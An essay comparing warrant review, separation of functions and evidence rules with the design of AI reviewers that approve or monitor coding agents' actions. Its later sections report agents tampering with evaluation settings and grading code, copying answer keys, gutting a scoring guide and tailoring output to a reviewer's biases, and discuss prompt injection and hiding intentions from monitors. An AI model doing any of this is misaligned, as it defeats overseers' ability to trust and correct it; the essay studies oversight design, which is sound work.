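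A magistrate has an easier task here because a warrant is written to set limits, while a message to a coding agent asks for work and leaves most limits unstated. One remedy is to require users to state them when it matters. Under auto mode's rules, a user's message can clear an otherwise blocked action only if it directly and specifically describes that action. An override in Codex likewise covers only the exact action the reviewer denied.

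Asking for specific consent means more prompts, though, and users reject only 3% of those. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for whole tasks. Some of those rejections are surely about design and not safety, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to dozens of small ones. A plan also resembles a proper warrant more closely than a single prompt or an allow-rule does, because it covers many steps but only for one job, and a reviewer could check each step against it.

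### How closely magistrates look

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much to rely on approval in advance. *Taking Warrants Seriously* (2012) cites Akhil Amar, who would replace the preference for warrants with a test of whether a search was reasonable, and Carol Steiker, who defends that preference as a "triumph of rules over standards". Reviewing an AI agent's action afterwards is a poor substitute for advance approval when the action has already deleted something. But advance approval helps only if the person or model giving it examines the request. There is good evidence about how carefully judges do this.

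De Figueiredo and colleagues studied 33,465 warrant applications that police in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's system records when a judge first opens an application and when the judge decides on it. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took a minute or less. These times are upper limits because they include any time the judge spent preparing the warrant or doing something else with the file open.

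The length of an application had almost no simple correlation with the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When the researchers controlled for other factors, they found that every 600 extra words added about a minute, a pace faster than most people read. They estimate that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the approved applications.

Some Utah judges think this is unfair. In The Salt Lake Tribune (2019), Judge Shaughnessy defended quick approvals, saying that he goes straight to the new information when an officer resubmits a corrected application. He also thought that judges could read routine requests for drink-driving blood tests in under 30 seconds. Steven Burton, of the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, answered that a judge who approves a sound warrant without reading it carefully is right only by chance. The later study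 found that resubmissions did not explain the speed, and that excluding drink-driving warrants raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds, to three minutes and 11 seconds.

The Utah Judiciary also disputes the study's data and methods. By its own figures, the average review takes about 12 minutes, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). Part of this disagreement may come from using different averages. The study's three minutes is a median, while its mean is about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. A few very long reviews can raise the mean a lot with little effect on the median.

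A fast approval can still be correct, so the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. They found several with very weak grounds, though they had expected most to be justified and did not claim otherwise. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One judge had taken 39 seconds to approve a warrant that named no person or address and identified its target only as a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. Read literally, it let the officer seize anyone's phone that fitted the description. The mistake was probably harmless, but the particularity requirement exists to prevent warrants that broad.

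### What an approval rate can show

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests, a higher rate than the Utah judges', but they measured this on requests that users had already approved. The figure therefore shows how often the reviewer agrees with users' approvals, and some users may have approved without looking. OpenAI presents the figure as a measure of usability and tests safety separately, on dangerous requests.

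An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or careless unless someone knows how many requests deserved approval. Suppose 10,000 requests include 50 harmful ones, and two reviewers each approve 99.1% of the total. One blocks 45 of the harmful requests and, by mistake, 45 harmless ones. The other blocks 90 requests at random and will usually catch none of the harmful ones.

A high approval rate can be a sign that review works. Police officers learn what judges will accept and have little reason to file applications that will fail, so expecting scrutiny may lead them to write better ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this could explain much of what they found, and they have no independent measure of how many applications met the legal standard. They also found evidence that neither automatic approval nor better applications fully explains the high rate. Judges spent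 a median of nearly seven minutes on the applications they denied, so they weren't approving everything automatically. But within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%, and several officers said they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on shift.

Review time helps show whether a judge considered all the material, because a judge can't weigh pages they haven't had time to read. It is weak evidence about a model, which processes all of its input however quickly it answers. A model can still give the decisive sentence too little weight. To test for this, reviewers can change that sentence and see whether the answer changes.

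*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on this principle. Each of its 50 scenarios pairs one operation, such as a payment, with four versions of the evidence about permission. Two versions authorise the operation and two do not, for instance because someone has withdrawn the permission. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half of the cases right.

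The researchers tested eight reviewer configurations on 160 of these cases, and two judged every case correctly. A filter designed to detect harmful content approved all 80 authorised requests, but also 72 of the 80 unauthorised ones. In a second set of 1,215 requests, drawn from public examples for access-control software, the most accurate model wrongly approved only one. It made the familiar mistake of treating a narrow permission as a broader one, letting a user view a folder when he owned only a document inside it.

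High denial rates can mislead as well. In one run, a small model had to set out its findings in a structured format, and all 80 unauthorised requests were blocked. The model denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because it could not use the model's answers. The same fault blocked most of the authorised requests, and only ten of those 80 went through.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't solve the problem either. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026) describes a control system that had perfect accuracy on the original cases but repeated its original answer after the researchers changed a decisive piece of evidence.

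Courts can't easily run such tests on judges, who would notice the same application coming back with one fact changed. Developers can run them on an automated reviewer thousands of times, which could make it easier to trust than a magistrate in this respect. But the test cases need to resemble real requests, and people who write test cases may not think of the ambiguous instructions that real users give.

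Records of outcomes would fill part of that gap. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges seldom learn whether the searches they approved found anything, so they have little chance to correct their sense of probable cause. A company that runs agents can compare each approval with what happened next, including whether the user had to undo the action. It should also keep denied requests. Utah's systems did not keep the text of denied applications for long, so the researchers could not compare what judges refused with what they allowed.

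### Acts that no permission covers

Legislatures sometimes take a decision away from magistrates, as some American states have done with no-knock warrants, which let police enter a home without announcing themselves. The judge who approved one for Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, where officers shot her dead in 2020, reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes. Six states now ban no-knock warrants entirely and Utah bans them for minor crimes, so judges cannot approve them in those cases, however strong the evidence is.

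Courts occasionally reach a similar result case by case. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to let Virginia operate on a robbery suspect to recover a bullet from his chest, even though the state had probable cause. Consent has limits too, since a victim's agreement is no defence to murder.

Auto mode's hard denies, such as the built-in rule against sending code or secrets to an outside destination, work like the no-knock bans. They are a reasonable response to the reviewer's tendency to interpret consent too broadly, because they block the action however the reviewer interprets the consent. Users with a legitimate reason to send the data can still send it, but they have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

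A hard deny still works only if the reviewer recognises that an action falls under it. Anthropic also provides permission rules that Claude Code enforces whatever the model decides. An organisation can use these to block a command before it reaches the reviewer. They are more predictable but more literal, so a differently worded command with the same effect may not match the pattern. For serious risks, it makes sense to use both.

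It also matters who can change the rules. Users can replace the default list of hard denies in their settings, which removes the built-in rule, but they cannot delete entries their organisation has imposed. Ordinary block rules are weaker, because an employee's personal exception can override one the organisation wrote. Anthropic does not load the reviewer's rules from a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could then include permissions for the agent.

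## Separating the investigator from the judge

Under the principle lawyers call separation of functions, whoever investigates or prosecutes a case does not decide it. In the United States, a prosecutor who made an important decision in a case may not rule on it after becoming a judge. But a judge who issues an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial, despite having already found that the suspect probably committed a crime. The same problem arises in automated review when one model flags a transcript and a second model, or the same one, decides whether the flag was right.

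### What the law forbids and what it allows

Many American agencies investigate companies, charge them and then rule on the charges. Congress regulated this in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. According to Justia's summary of *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the Supreme Court said that one of the Act's fundamental purposes was to curb the practice of having one person act as both prosecutor and judge. The inspector who presided over the deportation hearing in that case had not investigated the man facing deportation, but his ordinary duties included investigating similar cases.

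The main rule is section 554(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives). The official who hears the evidence also makes the first decision, and may not consult anyone on a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. The official also may not work under someone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. Anyone who investigates or prosecutes a case for the agency may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings.

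The section exempts applications for initial licences, cases about the rates and practices of utilities and carriers, and the agency's governing members. The last exemption matters most because the commissioners who run an agency can approve an investigation, vote to bring charges and later decide the case. The strict separation therefore applies only to the staff below them.

The leading case on whether the same body can fairly investigate and judge a case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, for alleged misconduct and then planned to hold its own hearing on suspending his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that combining the two roles does not by itself violate due process. It presumed that officials are honest and required anyone who objects to show,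 on a "realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", that the risk of prejudgment is too great. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, this has been the accepted view for decades, largely because of *Withrow*.

The Court gave the example of judges who issue arrest warrants and then try the case. It reasoned that finding probable cause and finding a violation are separate decisions with different purposes. It also distinguished an earlier case, *In re Murchison* (1955). There, a judge acting as a one-man grand jury had questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then convicted them himself. He had probably relied on his own impressions from the secret session, which nobody could test by cross-examination. But Larkin's lawyer had attended the board's investigative hearings and knew what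 its members had heard.

*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) limited when a former prosecutor may judge a case he once worked on. As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille had authorised his office to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly 30 years later, Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania, and he refused to withdraw from the case when Williams's challenge reached his court. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that he should have withdrawn, according to SCOTUSblog's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). The test is whether the judge earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision", as the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* reports it. Pennsylvania had called the authorisation a brief administrative act, but the majority, in a passage JD Supra quotes, saw a serious risk that such a judge would want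 to validate the earlier result, perhaps without realising it.

Castille was only one member of the court. The Death Penalty Information Center notes that the majority nevertheless thought his participation had affected the "whole adjudicatory framework", because judges on a panel deliberate together and may persuade one another.

In *Hauschildt v Denmark* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights looked more closely at what the judge had decided before trial. He had repeatedly ordered a man held in custody, then presided at his fraud trial. The court held that pre-trial decisions do not in themselves cast doubt on a judge's impartiality. But nine of the custody orders relied on a provision that required a "particularly confirmed suspicion" of guilt, so the question the judge had already decided was very close to the one he had to decide at trial. The court therefore found a violation of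 the right to an impartial tribunal.

These cases suggest checking whether the final reviewer in an automated pipeline took part in the earlier decision, and whether both stages decide the same question. A monitor that selects transcripts for closer review resembles the judge who issues a warrant. In Anthropic's auto mode, however, the fast filter and the slower second stage both decide whether to block the same command. Their questions are as close as those in *Hauschildt*, so it matters more that the second stage reaches its decision independently.

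### How an earlier decision affects human judges

Court records can't easily show whether ordering someone's detention makes a judge more likely to convict. Courts tend to detain suspects when the evidence is strong, so detained defendants would be convicted more often even if every judge were impartial.

Researchers in Sweden avoided this problem with an experiment in which 64 judges read eight written scenarios. In some scenarios the judge decided whether to detain the suspect, and in others the judge learned what a colleague had decided. Every judge then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, and reached a verdict. Judges who had ordered the detention themselves rated the incriminating evidence as stronger, and convicted more often, than judges who knew a colleague had ordered it.

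This is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as supporting an existing belief. Handing the case to a colleague reduced it. But the judges still considered detained defendants less trustworthy overall, so detention may affect even a judge who had no part in ordering it.

A second experiment, with 80 law students, tested an easier remedy. Some students rated each piece of evidence separately before rating the whole, while others gave only an overall rating. The separate ratings made the total evidence seem weaker but did not change the verdicts.

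German researchers found much less bias in 143 judges and prosecutors. The participants read a case file in which a father was suspected of severely injuring the victim, and one witness supported the suspicion. Depending on the version, a second witness either recognised the father's voice or thought the voice had sounded much too young. Participants rated the second witness about equally reliable and trustworthy in both versions. They judged the conditions in which the witness had heard the voice to be somewhat worse when the testimony favoured the father, even though the conditions were identical. That effect explained about 3% of the variation in the ratings, and a test of all three measures together found no significant difference. A follow-up with 519 students also found small effects.

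The two sets of results are compatible. The German participants read about someone else's suspicion and had no stake in it, while some of the Swedish judges had just ordered a person's detention. If commitment causes most of the bias, then the rule in *Williams* covers the right people, and an agency that separates its investigators from its hearing officers gets most of the benefit. However, both experiments used short written cases, and the participants knew their decisions would not send anyone to prison.

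### What a first-stage label does to an AI reviewer

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on AI reviewers. Each reviewer had to judge whether an agent had completed its task, given the full record of the agent's work and tools for checking the result, such as running code or querying a database. The tasks came from five datasets covering database changes, file organisation, web research, command-line work and repairs to real software. Automatic checks determined the right answers.

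The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model judged every case three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then judged the case three more times with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had already screened the agent's work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The sentence gave no evidence, and it was false whenever the model's first verdict was correct.

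| Reviewer | Correct verdicts without a note | Overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts without a note | Corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 232 | 150 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 289 | 120 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 273 | 126 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 247 | 81 (33%) |

The paper reports an effect of up to 40% of correct verdicts. Across individual pairs of model and dataset, the figure ranged from 3% to 77%, though the highest rests on only 47 verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate reviewer without a note, at 76%. When the researchers counted only the damage from false notes, its accuracy fell to 47%, the lowest of the four. Developers who chose a reviewer by its accuracy without a note would therefore have ended up with the one most easily swayed.

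In some failures, the reviewer searched less. For example, an agent that was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees had made up a 12-row table instead. Without a note, the reviewer checked the real tables and found the problem. With a note praising the work, it stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30 and rated the work 95% complete. In other failures, the reviewer invented a requirement that wasn't in the task.

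The third form, which the paper calls over-trust, was the most common in the two Claude models, accounting for 75% of the harmful changes by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. In these cases, the reviewer gathered the right evidence, reached the right conclusion and then gave the opposite verdict. After one database migration, for example, a reviewer confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived correctly, but then deferred to the expert, who disagreed, and failed the agent. A panel of three AI models, including Opus itself, sorted the failures into these types, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

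The Claude models changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more investigative steps, while the open-weight models changed them less often in longer runs. This is only a correlation, and harder cases may take more steps. But since over-trust happens after the reviewer has found the answer, telling it to investigate more seems unlikely to help much.

The wording of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which of several kinds of error an agent had made. When a note asserted that the errors were present, Sonnet marked 46–65% of the error types it would otherwise have left unmarked. When the note said that someone had flagged the errors and that they needed checking, the figure was 22–24%. Notes attributed to a human expert had the most influence, and those attributed to another AI model had the least, though still a substantial amount. Even a remark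 from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

Notes claiming failure were more persuasive than notes claiming success on four of the five datasets. This asymmetry matters for monitoring because a flag always suggests guilt and most flags are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flagged transcripts are harmful, and a second reviewer working alone would clear 90% of the harmless ones, wrongly upholding 95 flags. If seeing the first model's label reversed one in ten of its correct clearances, the reviewer would wrongly uphold about 86 more, nearly doubling its false alarms. The label would also help it catch some harmful cases it would have missed, but only 50 of the transcripts are harmful.

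Ignoring the label entirely can also cause errors, because the reviewer misses valid corrections. The best remedy that Brown and colleagues tested was a one-line instruction not to defer to any earlier verdict. For Sonnet, it cut the share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the reviewer would see, so it would probably work less well against an unexpected one.

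A more promising approach is to tell the second reviewer where the first stage saw a problem, but not what it concluded. For example, a note could say "Check the deletion at step 40", which saves the reviewer time, rather than "this agent destroyed data", which encourages the reviewer to agree. The first stage's confidence can go to whoever combines the verdicts afterwards.

Even without the label, a reviewer that receives only flagged cases can infer that each one looked suspicious to someone. A developer can mix in ordinary transcripts to weaken that inference and to estimate the reviewer's false positive rate.

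### Another prompt, context, model or company

Designers can put several different distances between the investigator and the judge.

The smallest separation is a new prompt in the same conversation, instructing the model to stop investigating and start judging. The model can still see its own conclusions. Even the order of the score and the reasons within a single answer can matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a reviewer that scored software quality. When it gave the score before the reasons, it exactly matched the reference scores 43% of the time. When it gave the reasons first, under the same scoring rules, the figure rose to 52%. The test covered only 54 software directories, and a model calibrated to human experts supplied the reference scores for 39 of them.

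A new context separates the roles more fully. The reviewer starts with an empty conversation and sees only what the designer gives it, as in the Swedish scenarios where a colleague had made the first decision. OpenAI's Auto-review works this way. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate call makes the approval policy easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. They found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and understanding what the user wanted. This is a reason to use a strong reviewer, but the results for Opus show that a developer should also test how easily it defers.

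A different model has different training as well as a separate conversation, so it may detect things that the first model misses. Using a model from another company can also reduce conflicts of interest. A company that sells an agent loses business if its own reviewer keeps blocking the agent, and the company may not want to publish evidence that the agent misbehaves. But an outside company also has a conflict of interest if it depends on the developer for payment.

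The ban on supervision in section 554(d) applies however separate the reviewer is from the agent. If the team responsible for making the agent popular can also rewrite the reviewer's instructions whenever users complain, one of the parties is supervising the reviewer, no matter who trained it. A different team should control the instructions and thresholds, and it should not report to managers whom the company rewards for the agent's sales.

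### Two designs that separate roles

PROCTOR, the system Wahi describes, improves the written instructions given to AI tools that review contracts, check compliance and assess software. Although it does not monitor agents or users, it has the same problem of one model proposing something and another approving it.

An early prototype shows why Wahi split the roles. One model repeatedly rewrote a reviewer's instructions, and the software kept whichever version scored best. In one rewrite, the model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could then no longer read the reviewer's answers, and it silently entered a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the reviewer's real answers were, so the software chose the version with the placeholder.

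PROCTOR divides the work among four roles:

1. The Critic examines failures and explains their cause, but may not propose new wording.
2. The Optimizer drafts a change from the Critic's diagnosis. It cannot run tests or apply the change.
3. The Teacher grades the draft and can reject it, but cannot write one.
4. The Orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved changes. It is the only role with tools.

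Fixed checks, such as a limit on the number of edits, come before the Teacher's review. The Teacher cannot approve a change that fails any of them.

Wahi ran the system for about 50 rounds on ten sets of cases and recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six involved changes that the Teacher had approved but that then made performance worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 89% to 33%. The later test, not the separate judge, caught these. The count is approximate because it includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi elsewhere credits only to a human audit.

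No comparison system combined the same checks with undivided roles, so how much the separation contributed is unknown. Another design, in which models argue for and against a score before a separate model decides, has not been tested.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a much larger separation of powers for agents that have different owners and trade with one another. Agents would write the rules as programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Ordinary software would carry out the rules, and humans would judge disputes and penalize the agents' owners. Ruan's earlier working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), objects to current systems that let an agent plan, carry out and evaluate its own work.

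Under the proposal's recusal rules, adjudicators could not judge a case involving an agent linked to them, and no one could be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type.

Little of this has been tested. Ruan and Zhang set out 23 hypotheses for an experiment with 200 agents, but they report no results beyond small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. The planned experiment uses a fixed program in place of human judges, so it could not show whether real judges would be careful or impartial. The earlier paper's case study, on cross-border payments, is also only a design.

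### When separate roles run on one model

Separating the investigator from the judge works for people partly because a second person has different training and different blind spots. Two copies of one model have the same training, so assigning them different roles may produce two opinions that are wrong about the same cases. PROCTOR runs every role on a single model family, and Wahi acknowledges that this makes it unclear which of its failures are specific to that family.

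Majority voting makes the problem easy to calculate. Suppose three reviewers each get 10% of cases wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

- exactly two: 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027
- all three: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The panel is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, far less often than any one member. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 uses the same reasoning to show that a large group of independent voters who are each right more often than not will almost always choose correctly.

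At the other extreme, three reviewers who always make the same mistakes are wrong together in 10% of cases, so the second and third add nothing. Between these extremes, suppose the reviewers always reach the same verdict in half of all cases and err independently in the other half. The panel's error rate is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8%, or 6.4%. Each reviewer is still wrong 10% of the time, but when one errs, any other given reviewer has a 55% chance of erring too, compared with 10% if they were fully independent.

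Shared errors make a unanimous vote even less reliable. With independent reviewers, all three agree in 73% of cases, and about one unanimous verdict in 730 is wrong. With the half-shared errors, about one unanimous verdict in 17 is wrong. If a company sends only split votes to a human reviewer, the reviewer will never see those mistakes.

Real models' errors are far from independent. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong options would give 33%. The 60% figure can't be used directly in the calculation above, because two reviewers who are both wrong about a yes-or-no verdict necessarily agree. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors.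 But larger and more accurate models also made similar errors when they came from different companies, so using a second strong model from another company gives less independence than one might expect.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. The overlap grew as models became more capable, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

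That result extends earlier work on self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more strongly. If the same tendency extends to actions, an agent's own model may judge the agent's actions leniently.

The newer evidence from agents is thin. Brown and colleagues noticed that false notes swayed Sonnet less than Opus on two datasets where Sonnet had done the original work, and suggested self-preference as a possible reason. But the notes also swayed Sonnet less on the other three datasets, so it may just be less deferential in general.

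Asking one model several times does not create an independent panel either. In the experiment with false notes, every verdict was already the majority of three runs, and the notes still changed hundreds of correct verdicts. Repetition reduces random variation between runs but does not correct a bias they share. Ruan and Zhang warn that their own proposal has the same problem. If all the agents that check a task run on one model, their errors become almost perfectly correlated and the check detects much less.

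A recusal rule could reduce some of this risk by barring a model from judging its own work or that of a closely related model, such as another version built from the same base model. *Williams* is also relevant to panels, since one biased judge could influence the rest. Reviewers that vote without seeing one another's answers can't pass on a bias in that way, and a developer who later finds one member unreliable can remove its vote and recount.

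The best replacement for a recused reviewer may be worse at the job, and using another company's model may mean sending it confidential code. An easier compromise is to let the usual model review everything and have an unrelated model also review a random sample. If the two disagree about 3% of that sample, people can examine those cases and estimate how much the usual reviewer misses. This doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make, so the sample also needs some cases whose correct answers the developer knows.

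### Making a reviewer forget

In one respect, separation is easier with models than with people. Castille could not undo his decision to seek the death penalty, and the Swedish judges could not forget having ordered a detention. Courts can solve this by finding another judge, but that costs money and can be hard in a small court. With a model, a developer can start a new conversation, which won't include the model's earlier conclusions unless someone supplies them.

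Wahi has the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher start each round with no memory of earlier rounds, and calls this "amnesia by design". The system keeps what it has learned in the instructions and a scorecard, both of which a person can read.

Forgetting addresses commitment to an earlier decision, which was the problem the Swedish experiment found. It doesn't change the model's training, so a fresh copy may make the same mistake for the same reasons. Saved memories, summaries and case notes can also bring the old opinion back. The later reviewer in the false-note experiment had no memory of an earlier verdict, but one sentence about someone else's verdict was often enough to sway it.

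PROCTOR makes an exception. If the Teacher rejects a draft, the Optimizer keeps the conversation for up to three attempts so that it can respond to the objections. Wahi concedes that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to this particular Teacher. Repeated review after a denial has the same problem. If a rejected action comes back with a new justification, a fresh reviewer won't be influenced by the first refusal, but it also won't have a record of the earlier attempts, so the software should count them. Auto-review similarly stops the agent after repeated denials to make the reviewer harder to game.

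### Keeping the agent away from its judge

Separating the investigator from the judge offers little protection if the agent under review can access the system that judges it. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 some of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A different or more careful reviewer would not have solved this problem, because the agents had gained access to the systems around the reviewer.

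Wahi saw a simpler version, in which agents that could read files found saved results from earlier tests, including the expected answers, and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, but the same system scored 68% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. The cheating came to light because the agents matched one case's faulty answer key, which no honest analysis could have done. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

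Courts rely on locked offices, secure pay and penalties for tampering to protect judges from the parties. For an automated reviewer, the most important protection is technical. Its instructions, settings and records should sit on systems that the agent under review cannot access, and that agent should not be able to switch the reviewer off or choose which reviewer hears its case. These barriers do not stop an agent that is strategically hiding its intentions from submitting a request that looks harmless, as Trębacz and colleagues point out.

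An agent can also adapt to its judge without breaking into anything. In another of Wahi's tests, the model that wrote instructions detected, from the scores alone, that a reviewer favored certain legal phrases, and it told the contract tool to put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that the reviewer accepted rose from 23% to 80%, but the tool became no better at finding defects.

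If developers train or tune an agent on a reviewer's verdicts, they need a second reviewer whose verdicts never feed back into that process. PROCTOR sets aside some test cases for this purpose and reports only the overall pass rate on them, not which cases failed. The precaution works well only with enough cases. One of Wahi's sets had 19 cases held back, but most had four to eight, so a single case could move the result by 12 percentage points or more.

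## What the reviewer is allowed to see

A reviewer that took no part in the investigation can still be misled by what it reads, as when a false note from an earlier screener led to correct verdicts being overturned. Courts deal with this by keeping some relevant evidence from the people who decide the facts.

### Why courts exclude relevant evidence

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice counts as unfair only when it invites a decision on an improper ground, since all damaging evidence hurts one side's case. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors charged a man with having a gun despite a felony conviction. He offered to admit the conviction so that the jury would not hear that it was for a violent assault, but the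 trial judge let the prosecutors name the crime. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because the name proved almost nothing beyond what he had offered to admit and might lead jurors to convict him for being a violent man.

Rule 404 limits evidence of character and past acts. A prosecutor may not use an old burglary to argue that the defendant is the sort of person who burgles houses and therefore burgled this one. The prosecutor may use it for another purpose, such as showing that the defendant knew how to disable a particular alarm. Past acts often help predict behaviour, but in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) the Supreme Court worried that juries give them too much weight.

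Hearsay is a statement made outside the proceeding that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, so the jury can't find out whether the speaker saw badly, misremembered or lied. There are many exceptions, such as routine business records. A party's own earlier words are also admissible when the other side offers them, but the party usually can't offer them in its own favour.

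### Whether a reviewer resembles a judge or a jury

These rules relax when a judge decides the facts without a jury. Appeals courts presume that trial judges ignore evidence they should not have heard, and one federal appeals court called it a "useless procedure" to exclude evidence from such a trial as unfairly prejudicial. Shielding the judge is also impractical, because the judge has to read a document before ruling on whether to admit it. The Administrative Procedure Act relaxes the rules further for agencies, letting them accept almost any evidence that is relevant and not repetitive.

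Judges are less able to ignore inadmissible information than the law presumes. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested this by giving American judges written cases, some of which included such information. Judges who had learned of a privileged conversation or an old conviction decided differently from those who hadn't, although judges disregarded a confession that police had obtained unlawfully.

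I would treat an AI reviewer like a jury and keep prejudicial evidence from it, although it resembles a professional judge in some ways. Like a judge, it applies written rules to thousands of similar cases and can give reasons. But judges are allowed to see prejudicial evidence on the assumption that they can set it aside, and models seem poor at this. Telling a reviewer not to defer to earlier verdicts made it ignore some false notes, but also some true ones.

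An AI reviewer is easier to shield from prejudicial material than a human jury, because software can remove a whole category of material before the review starts, without anyone reading it first. The disadvantage is that a filter doesn't weigh each item individually, as a judge does under Rule 403. A filter that removes all file contents also removes the one file that would have shown the action to be harmless.

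### What two deployed reviewers see

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review both use a model to decide whether an agent's action may run, but they give the model different evidence.

| Material | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed action | Yes, the bare command | Yes, the full approval request |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones |
| Results of those calls | No | Relevant ones |
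| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Suppose the agent in the remote-branch example had written that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier. Auto mode's reviewer wouldn't see that claim. It would see the request to "clean up old branches" and the delete command, and would have to decide whether the request authorised the command. Auto mode even strips the short descriptions that an agent attaches to its commands.

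The system also hides tool results from the reviewer, because hostile text from web pages and files enters the conversation through them, and a reviewer that never reads that text can't be misled by it. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to a website and the agent tries to follow them, the reviewer only needs to see that the user never asked for this. The agent still reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

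Anthropic tested other versions in which the reviewer saw more or less of the transcript. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results lowered performance on its test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and let the agent's account of events influence the verdict. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it caught dangerous actions most often, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. These comparisons rest on a small set of real cases, and Anthropic gives no figures for the versions it rejected.

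Under the chosen rule, the reviewer can't always tell where a piece of information came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the rule makes the reviewer more resistant to prompt injection.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more context and accepts more exposure as a result. It says the reviewer sees a compact transcript that includes the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs. The reviewer can also look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does. The agent can briefly justify its request. Cunningham's code change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, kept this justification as a labelled field in the request and stopped the software from repeating it elsewhere as loose text.

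The reviewer still seems to work when it reads hostile text. In Trębacz and colleagues' tests with invented cases, it refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files, and 90.3% of overeager actions. But human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Auto mode let through about nine of the 52 real overeager actions in its test (17%). That looks worse than Auto-review's miss rate of about 10%, but real cases may be harder than invented ones, and a fair comparison would run both rules on the same actions.

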